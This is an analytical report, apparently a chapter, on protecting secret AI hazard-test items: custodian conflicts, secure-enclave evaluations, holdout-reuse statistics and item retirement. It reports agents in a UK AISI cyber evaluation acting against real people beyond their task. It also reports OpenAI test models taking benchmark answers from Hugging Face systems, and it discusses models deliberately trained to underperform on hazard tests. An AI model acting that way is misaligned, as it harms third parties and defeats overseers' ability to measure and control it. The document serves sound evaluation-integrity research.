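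The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), include that statement. Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes, and it keeps a public list of retired models. It still shares conversations with developers and keeps the results of unreleased versions private. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to set a fixed limit on versions, such as three at a time.

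Arena's finances have also changed. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had $100 million in annualized revenue from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other companies. Its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. Anyone who entrusts questions to a university group should plan for the possibility that it will become a company that sells to the developers it tests.

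### MLCommons: the tested companies help write the rules

MLCommons, which manages AILuminate and its secret official prompts, is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit. US tax law uses this category for trade associations and other business leagues, which promote their members' shared interests, and places charities in a different one. Sponsors pay for AILuminate, and outside organizations contribute staff to the working group that develops it.

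MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the organizations whose people have taken part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all make models that AILuminate can grade. The list also includes universities, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. This breadth makes it harder for one company to dominate, but developers share an interest in rules that are easy to satisfy.

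A company could benefit from such a role without seeing a secret prompt, by influencing the definitions of hazards, the instructions for graders or the cut-offs for each grade. For example, AILuminate checks medical advice only for a disclaimer. This rule is convenient for developers, but it is also much cheaper to apply than a medical review, so its convenience is not evidence that developers asked for it. To let outsiders judge such cases, a consortium should publish who proposed each rule, who voted on it and how much each sponsor pays.

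Excluding developers would remove the conflict of interest but also much of the expertise, because developers know how their models fail and which tests are practical to run. A reasonable compromise is to let them comment publicly on the rules while people with no stake in the results make the decisions.

### Safeguards and their limits

**Disclosure of funding.** Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with developers. For a hazard test, it should cover payments, investments and any access to the items, and item writers should see it before they agree to contribute. But a reader who learns that a developer provides 30% of the custodian's income cannot tell how much, if at all, that has changed a score. Disclosure also does little when every available custodian has similar clients.

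The contract should make the custodian the owner of the items, even if a developer pays for them. It should deny the developer any access to the items and any veto over publication, and forbid the developer to train on items it sees by accident. If a tested company buys a stake in the custodian, the contract should require the custodian to hand the secret set to another body. These clauses would have prevented most of the problems with FrontierMath. They cannot stop a dissatisfied sponsor from declining to pay for the next set of items, and the training ban is hard to enforce without further secret items that could reveal a breach.

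Separate groups can write the test items, keep the full set and grade the answers. Item writers do not need to know which models will take the test, and graders do not need to know which model gave an answer. In the classified US benchmark, the National Security Agency instead both sets the test and judges the results.

Separation works only if each writer knows a small part of the test. Suppose ten people each write 50 of the 500 secret items, and one of them sells those 50 to a developer. The developer could train a model that would have scored 64% to fail those items, lowering its score to about 58%, below the threshold. With 25 writers of 20 items each, a sale by one writer would lower the score only to about 61%. But a larger group is harder to vet, and few people may have the expertise to write items on a subject such as dangerous viruses. Many of those experts may already write training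 data for developers.

The custodian should register every attempt before it begins, limit each company to the same number of attempts, and publish all the results. If a company needs a second attempt after fixing a fault, the custodian can use new questions and report both scores. These rules prevent a company from hiding bad results, but the company can still practice privately on the published set and submit only its most promising version.

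Luck also affects comparisons between companies that each have one attempt. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines 14 public benchmarks and finds that luck raised the top score by more than one percentage point in seven of them. Similarly, the model that looks safest among many in a hazard test is probably somewhat more dangerous than its score suggests.

**A second custodian.** Another body can write its own secret items to the same specification and test the same models. If a developer has obtained the first custodian's items and trained its model to fail them, the model should do better on the second set. The two custodians can calibrate the difficulty of their sets on older models that neither developers nor custodians have a reason to manipulate. With 500 items in each set, a gap of more than about 6 points would be hard to explain by chance. A second set of only 100 items would cost less but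 could reveal only gaps of more than about 11 points. The second body must have different sponsors and writers, and a source of model access that does not depend on the developers' approval. Otherwise both custodians may be lenient in the same way, and comparing their scores will not reveal it.

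## Running the test without giving the questions away

A custodian usually has to test an unreleased model through the developer's servers. Every item reaches those servers as readable text, so the developer can see the whole secret set after one official run. Even a tenth of the set, the share that one dishonest item writer might sell, could be enough to train a later model to score below the threshold. The developer would not need the answer key, because any useless answer counts as wrong.

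Cybersecurity challenges expose even more to the developer. The custodian can keep the vulnerable machine on its own premises, but the model has to read the output of every command it runs. All of that output, including the flag if the model finds it, passes through the developer's servers.

### Who has to trust whom

Outside testers usually rely on a developer's promise to protect their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says Google has long used contracts and "zero-logging" protocols for this. Some developers offer certain customers a no-data-retention option. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether developers use this option for outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they keep to it. The makers of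 the reasoning test ARC-AGI therefore created a "semi-private" set for models that run on developers' servers. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that set but not on their fully private one.

A custodian could use the same idea to check a promise by sending 250 of the secret items through the developer's servers and saving the other 250 for an arrangement that doesn't expose them. If a later model did more than about 9 percentage points worse on the exposed half, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The table compares the available arrangements.

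| Arrangement | What the custodian must trust | What the developer must trust | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, with a no-logging contract | The developer, completely | The custodian, very little | Nobody outside can check the promise |
| Weights on the custodian's machines | That the developer supplied the right model | The custodian's security | Developers of closed models rarely agree |
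| Testing on the developer's premises | That the developer's machines keep no copy | The visitors' conduct | Outsiders must inspect the machines |
| A neutral intermediary who sees everything | The intermediary | The intermediary | Finding a body that both sides accept |
| A secure enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved software | The same | Reviewing the code |

If the developer has already published the weights, the custodian can easily download the model and run it privately. NIST offers a similar voluntary service, described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which it tests models on unseen data in its own sequestered environment. Closed models are much harder to obtain because their weights are valuable and potentially dangerous. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted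 frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights where they are, but the items still have to be loaded onto a machine the developer owns. The custodian would have to inspect that machine, disconnect it from the network, and wipe or remove its storage afterwards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) treats such physical safeguards as one part of a toolkit, alongside legal agreements and technical measures such as enclaves. It is sensible to combine them, for example by having a contract that forbids training on the items even when the technology should already prevent it.

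### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an outside evaluation is reliable only if it protects both sides' secrets. They use sets to describe the problem. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs to know from the evaluator. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> be the corresponding sets for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if *P*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> overlap, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> overlap as well.

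Much of the information that would help evaluators is information that developers may want to keep secret. For example, evaluators could use a model's training data to tell whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a similar example in the data. Seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word can also help them make scores less noisy, but those probabilities can reveal details of the model's design.

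The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer has no real need to read the questions. But it does want assurance that the evaluators stay within agreed limits and protect whatever they learn about the model. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch them work, which reveals the questions. This part of the conflict would disappear if the developer could control what the evaluators do without reading their prompts.

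Bucknall and colleagues think evaluators' privacy has received too little attention because outside testing is voluntary, so evaluators accept whatever privacy developers give them. They found the same neglect in most technical proposals. Several use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. These proposals protect the model but assume its owner can see the whole audit. A badly drafted law could make the opposite mistake, protecting evaluators' privacy but putting the model's weights at risk.

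One objection is that evaluators' work should be open to scrutiny by the public as well as the developer. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling but answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without exposing their tests, and that less sensitive evaluations can be more open. Another objection is that developers know their own models best and could help evaluators who showed them their methods. Anthropic made this point after an outside audit of one of its models. Such help matters for hazard tests because a poor set-up can hide much of what a model can do. But a developer can help without seeing secret items, by recommending prompts and settings and demonstrating on the published set that they work.

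### How an enclave evaluation works

A secure enclave is isolated hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that the processor creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company employee who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

The user also needs to know which program is running inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce signatures that the user can check against the manufacturer's public certificates. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that layer changes. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, producing a report called an attestation. The user supplies a random number for the chip to include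 in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user sends data only if every fingerprint matches the expected value.

A fingerprint alone shows that some fixed program is running, but not what the program does. Ideally the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets a program with the same fingerprint. A custodian can then compile the code and compare fingerprints itself, or ask an auditor to.

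Trask and colleagues turn this protection against the machine's operator into protection between two users. For the troubleshooting test, their procedure would go as follows:

1. The developer and the custodian agree on what to compute and who will receive the result. One of them rents the enclave, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
2. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
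3. If the programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret, such as invented items in the right format. The other side uses it to write and try out code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The custodian uploads the 500 items and the code that presents them. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, without seeing the weights or the items, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
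6. The enclave runs the model, releases the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

The review in step 5 is awkward because the developer's code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two grids of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The custodian then knows that the hidden code cannot send the items anywhere, without knowing exactly what it calculates.

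The custodian also has to control what leaves the enclave. The developer could learn almost nothing about the items from a total score, but could read all of them in a transcript. In the basic design, only aggregate figures leave, and they go to the evaluator, so grading has to be automated inside the enclave. If people grade the answers, the responses have to leave too, encrypted so that only the custodian can read them.

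### The 2024 rehearsal and the 2026 pilot

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Nothing in the rehearsal was secret, since the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published years earlier, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

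On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first runs with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unpublished AILuminate prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests used enclaves on Google's cloud and OpenMined's program PySyft, which handles the submission and approval of code. AVERI's run needed a single NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI.

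The AILuminate prompts came from the reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them.

The pilot mainly showed that two organizations with something to lose were willing to do this and got it to work. Trask and colleagues don't report scores, the number of prompts, or a comparison with an ordinary run on Google's servers. Such a comparison could show whether the enclave changes a model's answers.

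They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA and did not measure in the pilot. The overhead may be higher for tests that examine a model's internal activity. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a demonstration by the organization Pour Demain in which evaluators could record and alter that activity. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38%. For a test of a few hundred questions, even that overhead costs little compared with the price of a single unpublished software flaw. Items sent through a developer's servers should count as exposed and be replaced, so a custodian that can reuse an item built on such a flaw with the next developer saves far more than the enclave costs.

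Staff time is the larger expense. Legal agreements and code review were the main burden in 2026, as in the rehearsal. Whoever runs a standardized test would have to repeat both with every developer, although much of the work should carry over from one model to the next.

The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways:

- **Hidden code.** Gemini relies on Google's own software, and replacing all of it with public components would have been too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.
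- **Unrepeatable builds.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot compile an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys. They have to trust the fingerprints that Google publishes.
- **Google's role in the attestation.** Google's services both sign and verify the report of what is running in the enclave.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts and responses. Given these three gaps, that is true only if Google's software and services behaved as Google described. There is no sign that they didn't, but the exercise was meant to remove the need to trust Google on this.

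### Whether a developer's own cloud is neutral

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which had also developed the model and was the party AVERI needed to hide its prompts from. To read them, Google would still have had to defeat Intel's and NVIDIA's protections or misuse its part in the attestation, which is much harder than reading a server log. The arrangement therefore protects prompts better than a no-logging promise does, but Google was not a neutral host. Google is also among OpenMined's early funders, and half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report on the pilot list Google as an affiliation.

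A custodian can reduce this dependence by renting the enclave from a company that did not develop the model. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute. The custodian should also check the chip makers' signatures itself. A developer may hesitate to put its weights on a competitor's machines. But if it doesn't trust an enclave to protect its weights there, the custodian has little reason to trust an enclave on the developer's machines to protect the test items.

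Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier types of enclave by, for instance, measuring how long operations take or deliberately causing faults. Such leaks are harder to prevent with large models, which must be split across processors. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 processors like the one in the pilot. After the rehearsal, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between such processors could reveal information about the model. Enclaves spanning many machines are the next step planned after the pilot, so the method has not yet been demonstrated on the models that matter most for hazard testing.

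### What a successful run leaves unproved

Even a perfect enclave protects the prompts only during the run. It cannot show that nobody leaked them earlier, and it does not protect them on AVERI's own computers. The reserve prompts were a good choice because no developer's server had ever received them and their suppliers had signed strict confidentiality agreements. The evidence for both facts comes from MLCommons' records and contracts.

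The attestation is equally silent on whether the items measure the hazard. An enclave will faithfully run a test with wrong answer keys.

The custodian also needs to know that the tested model is the one the public will use. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer could substitute a different version, because a model that scores well in an evaluation may be less useful commercially. Unlike Volkswagen, the developer would not need software to detect the test, since it controls the model and knows when the test takes place. An enclave can compute a fingerprint of the weights, which Tinfoil mentions as a benefit for auditors, but the fingerprint identifies only the model in the enclave. To connect it with the public service, the developer would also have to run that service in enclaves and let outsiders compare fingerprints. A commitment, a published fingerprint that later proves a file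 was not changed, could record which weights the custodian tested. Trask and colleagues do not describe any fingerprint comparison with the public Gemini service.

For hazard tests, the custodian often wants a version of the model without refusal training. Its weights differ from those of the public model, so the two fingerprints will never match, even if the developer is honest. The custodian could test both versions in the enclave, check that the ordinary version matches the public service, and compare the two versions on harmless questions. The public model's filters and tools would need separate tests.

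### Agent tasks and internet access

The troubleshooting test suits an enclave well because its inputs and outputs are all text. An agent that uses tools is harder to contain. If it searches the web for advice on a secret item, the search terms may reveal the item to the search company and to anyone who monitors the connection, so the custodian can't list web access among the functions that send nothing out.

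Many cyber tasks don't require internet access. The custodian can place the vulnerable machine, the hacking tools and an offline copy of the reference manuals inside the protected environment. Each addition gives the developer more code to review and increases the chance of a flaw that exposes the weights. Testing offline is also less realistic, because a real attacker would have a web browser.

Giving agents internet access during a test creates risks beyond leaked questions. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October,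 after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

Real-time monitoring conflicts with an enclave that releases only a final score. The custodian can solve this by receiving an encrypted copy of the agent's actions as they happen, or by running an automated monitor inside the enclave. Either way, the developer must accept not seeing what its model is doing, and the custodian is fully responsible for stopping the model.

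Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could stop a run if the model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the system they describe takes the fingerprint when the software loads. They warn that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the enclave has issued its report, and a capable model might do the same. Preventing such changes would require repeated checks during the run.

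In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models under test had taken benchmark answers from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). A custodian therefore has to consider that the model itself might obtain the answer key, even when the developer is honest. An enclave that hides the key from the cloud company offers no protection if the model can reach the key from inside.

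For the troubleshooting test, the custodian can keep the answer key on a machine with no connection to the enclave and mark the decrypted answers there. A flag challenge needs its flag on the target machine, but the custodian can create a new flag for every run and keep official solutions elsewhere. NIST advises evaluators to search transcripts for cheating and to state clearly which tools and sources a model may use. The custodian can follow this advice only if the full transcript leaves the enclave in a form that only the custodian can read.

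## Replacing questions and keeping scores comparable

An enclave can stop a developer from reading the secret items, but the developer still learns its model's scores, and these alone can gradually make a secret set less useful. Suppose a model gets 320 of the 500 secret troubleshooting items right. The developer then submits a version that fails every question about PCR, a method of copying DNA, but is otherwise identical. If the score drops to 302, the developer knows that 18 of the items the model got right involve PCR. More such submissions would show which topics appear most often on the test. The developer could then train the model to fail on those topics while keeping the rest of its dangerous knowledge.

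A test is certain to be unseen only until its first use. The claim in the description of an event at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that private, constantly refreshed tests make contamination "impossible by design" is therefore overstated. After the first use, the custodian has to replace items sooner if the developer can record them than if the developer gets back only scores.

### How scores wear out a hidden set

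Statisticians call a hidden set used for checking results a holdout. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) explains why a holdout normally works only once. Its score is reliable if the developer chose the model without any information about the holdout. If the developer uses that score to decide what to try next, which is called adaptive use, the next model is partly fitted to the quirks of the hidden items.

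The researchers measured the effect on simulated data from which nothing could be learned. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label. A simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined them into one predictor and tested it on the same holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy could not be better than 50%.

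*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could do this deliberately on a test of *n* yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits *k* sets of random answers, keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, and then answers each question with the majority answer from those sets. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). On 500 questions, 100 sets of random answers would produce a score of about 60% with no knowledge of the subject. A developer that wants a low score could instead keep the sets that scored below 50%.

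Ordinary competitors distort scores much less. Blum and Hardt also examined a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. They found little overfitting to the 3,600 examples behind the public scores. A custodian therefore needs to worry about scores mainly when a developer has a strong reason to manipulate them.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

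Blum and Hardt's defense is to report fewer scores. Under their Ladder method, the host chooses a step η, such as 4 percentage points. It reports a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by more than η, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In a hazard test, where the developer wants a low score, a new score would have to be lower than the previous best by more than η. If a developer's first version scored 64%, the host would report 64%. If a second version scored 63%, the host would report 64% again, and if a third scored 57%, it would report 56%. The developer would not learn about small differences, so it could not build on them.

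With ordinary scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items. Under the Ladder, the error in the best reported score is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, thousands of submissions add little error if the test is large.

The Ladder helps a small test much less. With 500 items, and ignoring the constants that both formulas omit, its error becomes the smaller of the two only after about 36 submissions. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points over ten submissions, the full theorem requires more than 200,000 items. The Ladder also hides worse results, since a developer whose next model scored 75% would still be told "64%". The custodian would have to give the regulator the real score and use the Ladder only for its replies to the developer.

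The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, set out in full, needs a set that the analyst can see and one that stays hidden. The published and secret halves of the troubleshooting test could play these roles. The custodian's software would do the following for each model:

1. Calculate the model's scores on both halves.
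2. If they differ by less than a limit of, say, 4 points, plus a little random noise, report the published score. The developer could have calculated this itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, report the secret score with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the analyst asks for *m* scores and wants every reported score to be within τ of the truth, except with probability β. The number of hidden items must then be at least proportional to

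(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The number of requests again matters only through its logarithm. *B*, the number of times the two scores disagree, determines how much of the holdout is used up. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of adaptive questions a holdout can support grows in proportion to *n* with ordinary reuse and to *n*² with this method.

The method worked in the simulation with 10,000 hidden examples, but the proof would require millions of items to guarantee an error of 5 points over just ten requests. The method can also mislead regulators when a score is near the threshold. If a model scored 58% on the published half and 61% on the secret half, the method would report 58%, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that the model was below 60%.

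### How many attempts to allow

Dwork and colleagues also use a simple counting argument that works better for small tests. The developer submits one model on its first attempt. If the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail", the developer can choose a different next model for each answer, so there are at most two candidates for the second attempt, four for the third, and so on. Over *t* attempts, the developer could have submitted any of *N* = 2<sup>*t*</sup> − 1 models. If the custodian reports exact scores, each answer has 501 possible values, and *N* is roughly 501<sup>*t*−1</sup>. With 95% confidence, every one of these models has a score within √(ln(40*N*)/2*n*) of its true ability. The table gives this margin in percentage points for *n* = 500.

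| Attempts | Developer chooses all models in advance | Developer hears pass or fail | Developer hears exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 13 | 35 |

These are upper limits, and the formula is cautious even for one attempt, where the usual margin is about 4 points. But they show how much the custodian can reduce the possible error by telling the developer less. Under these limits, after five attempts with exact scores, a model with a true ability of 75% could score 58% and stay below the threshold. If the developer hears only pass or fail, such a model should score at least 66%.

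A sensible rule for the troubleshooting test would allow each developer five attempts on each secret set, telling the developer only whether it passed and giving the regulator the exact score. The custodian can publish exact scores when it retires the set. Buyers who want to compare models sooner could get scores rounded to the nearest five points, which gives a margin of about 13 points after five attempts.

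The limit has to cover subsidiaries and partners too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds *M* accounts, the Ladder needs a number of items proportional to *M*/ε³ to keep the error within ε. If a developer entered through four companies, the test would need four times as many items.

### When the developer can record the items

These results assume that the developer cannot read the secret questions together with their answers. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the questions stop being useful much sooner. Suppose each run draws 100 of the 500 secret questions at random and the developer saves them. Each run misses any given question with probability 0.8, so after *r* runs the developer has seen, on average, 1 − 0.8<sup>*r*</sup> of the set. That is 20% after one run, 36% after two, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

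The test can fail long before the fifth run. If a model would score 64% and its developer trains it to answer incorrectly on the 20% of items it has already seen, its expected score on the second run is 51%. A model that would score 90% falls below the threshold after two recorded runs, with an expected score of about 58%.

Random draws are a poor choice here because they reuse old items while new ones are still available. If the custodian instead divides the set into five blocks of 100 and uses each block once, the items in all five runs will be new to the developer. However, each run will have a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with 4 for a run that uses all 500 items.

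The custodian should also record which developer has seen which items. A block of items that has passed through one company's servers is still new to another, unless the companies share it or an employee takes it to a new job. So four developers could each take five runs on the same 500 items.

### The GRE in 1994

Exam organizers faced the same problem when they moved tests from paper to computers. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a test for admission to graduate schools in the United States. Its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), offered the paper version four times a year with new questions each time. In November 1993 it introduced a computer version, available almost any day. The computer chose each question from a pool, depending on the candidate's previous answers. According to FairTest's critique *ETS and Test Cheating*, ETS used one pool until September 1994 and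 a second for the next three months.

In late 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take the computer test once each and remember as many questions as they could. The Los Angeles Times article *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that together they collected 70–80% of the questions. Kaplan said it had not distributed them and only wanted to expose the weakness.

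The exposure formula shows why so few people were enough. Twenty employees who each brought back a random 7% of the pool would have collected about three quarters of it. The president of ETS later said that the employees' tests had overlapped heavily, so each employee probably remembered more than 7%. A developer with a server log doesn't need anyone to memorize items, because the log records every item word for word.

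According to court documents quoted by FairTest, two ETS test developers had warned a year before the launch that groups might memorize parts of the pool and combine them. After Kaplan's experiment, ETS stopped computer testing for a week and arranged to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. It also planned more pools and hundreds of additional questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). ETS sued Kaplan, which agreed to pay $150,000 and not to copy questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

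These measures did not end the problem. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* describes a later investigation in which ETS found current and past questions on Chinese and Korean websites. ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only where test takers used these sites, and it then suspended the computer test there. The custodian of a hazard test can make similar comparisons between developers, but it should also look for unexplained falls in scores.

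### China's question banks

In China, developers write much of the test themselves and have to keep renewing it. The national standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers 31 risks, from inciting subversion to violating privacy. It describes three question banks: at least 2,000 questions to check whether a model produces prohibited content, 500 that it should refuse and 500 that it should answer. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and 300 from each of the others. To pass, the model must give responses free of the listed risks to at least 90% of the questions from the first bank, refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

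The standard calls for updates to the banks at least once a month but doesn't specify how many questions to replace, so changing a handful might be enough. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the rules on question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". A predecessor from February 2024, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had sections on the question banks in its main text. In practice, regulators may ask for far more than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

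The standard's examples of safety measures include training a model on a bank of test questions and then testing it again. This can make a model safer if the questions cover the dangers well. But if the developer wrote the questions and trained on them, a good score cannot show whether the improvement extends to other questions.

Regulators therefore also run tests. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide to registering AI models, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure. The developer submits its test questions and test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without. The provincial internet regulator tests the model, and if it passes, the national regulator reviews it again. Davies (2024) also reports in *Communist AI?* that national officials test models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

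Officials probably use questions the developer has never seen, but the Guangzhou guide doesn't specify whose questions they use. The best evidence comes from a Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a team of officials came to its office to carry out the audit. The company failed without understanding why, asked other companies for advice, and passed on the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". This is consistent with secret questions, but the company might also have known the questions and not how the officials judged the answers.

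Developers that have taken the test can pass on what they learned, as the Hangzhou company's peers apparently did. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report that agencies now make a business of preparing chatbots for the official test.

### When to retire items, and what replacements cost

A custodian should decide in advance when to retire an item, because later it will be tempted to keep items that it lacks the resources to replace. If an item has passed through a developer's servers, the custodian should not use it to test that developer's models again. If the item or a close copy appears online, the custodian should retire it for everyone, along with any variants written from the same original.

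Unexpected results are another reason to replace items. If a model is tested on 400 used items and 100 new ones of similar difficulty, a gap of more than about 11 points between its scores on the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The custodian should then retire all the used items, whichever group has the higher score, because it can't tell which of them are affected.

Items that every model answers correctly no longer help distinguish models near the threshold. But removing them makes the test harder, so the custodian should replace them only when it introduces a new set and adjusts the scores.

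The size of the reserve depends on how carefully the custodian tracks exposure. Suppose four developers each take the test twice a year and need 100 unfamiliar items each time. If no item may be used twice, the custodian needs 800 new items a year. If each item may be used once per developer, 200 are enough. In either case, the custodian should also keep a complete spare set of 500 items in case the current set leaks. Writing the spare set after a leak could leave regulators without a usable test for months.

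Only about two thirds of the problems written for the secret arithmetic set GSM1k passed the quality checks. At that rate, a custodian needs about 153 drafts for every 100 usable items. If writing and checking a draft costs $1,000, an invented but plausible figure, 200 new items a year would cost about $307,000 and 800 would cost $1.2 million. Cybersecurity tests built on unpublished software flaws cost far more to renew.

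Tests of ordinary programming are much cheaper to renew because people report and fix new bugs every day. The newer alternatives to SWE-bench collect their tasks from these reports and fixes. Hazard tests have no comparable public supply. Items based on published accidents or research would draw on material already in the models' training data, and the most dangerous material should not be public at all. A language model could write drafts cheaply, but experts would still have to check them, and the model's developer might see them.

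Publishing harmless retired items lets outsiders look for mistakes and gives all developers the same practice material. Without publication, a developer that has recorded many test runs has a private collection of items that a newcomer lacks. According to FairTest, New York extended some of its disclosure rules to computerized exams partly to give all candidates equal access to used questions. Dangerous items have to stay secret after retirement, so established developers will keep this advantage in some subjects.

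### Putting old and new scores on one scale

A new set will rarely be exactly as hard as the old one. If the custodian writes a large pool of items at once and assigns them to sets at random, scores on two sets of 500 should typically differ by no more than about three percentage points. Sets written in different years can differ much more, because the writers change or react to better models. The custodian then has to equate the scores, which means converting results on the new set to the scale of the old one.

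One way to keep scores comparable is to use reference models, a fixed group of models that answer both the old and new question sets. Suppose five of them average 55% on the old troubleshooting set and 49% on the new one. Since the models have not changed, the new set must be harder for them. A new model then scores 56% on the new set, which looks like a pass because it is below the 60% threshold.

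The simplest conversion uses log-odds. For a score *p*, this is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The method assumes that the change in difficulty moves every model's log-odds by the same amount:

- The reference models' log-odds are 0.20 on the old set and −0.04 on the new one, so the new set lowers log-odds by 0.24.
- The new model's log-odds are 0.24. Adding 0.24 gives 0.48.
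- Log-odds of 0.48 correspond to a score of 62%.

The new model would therefore have scored about 62% on the old set, which is over the threshold. Adding the six-point difference gives the same answer here. But for a model that scored 95% on the new set, it would give 101%, while the log-odds method gives 96%.

The custodian can convert the threshold instead of the scores. A score of 60% on the old set corresponds to 54.1% on the new one, so a model would count as dangerous if it answered at least 271 of the 500 questions correctly. The custodian should announce the new threshold before any developer takes the new test.

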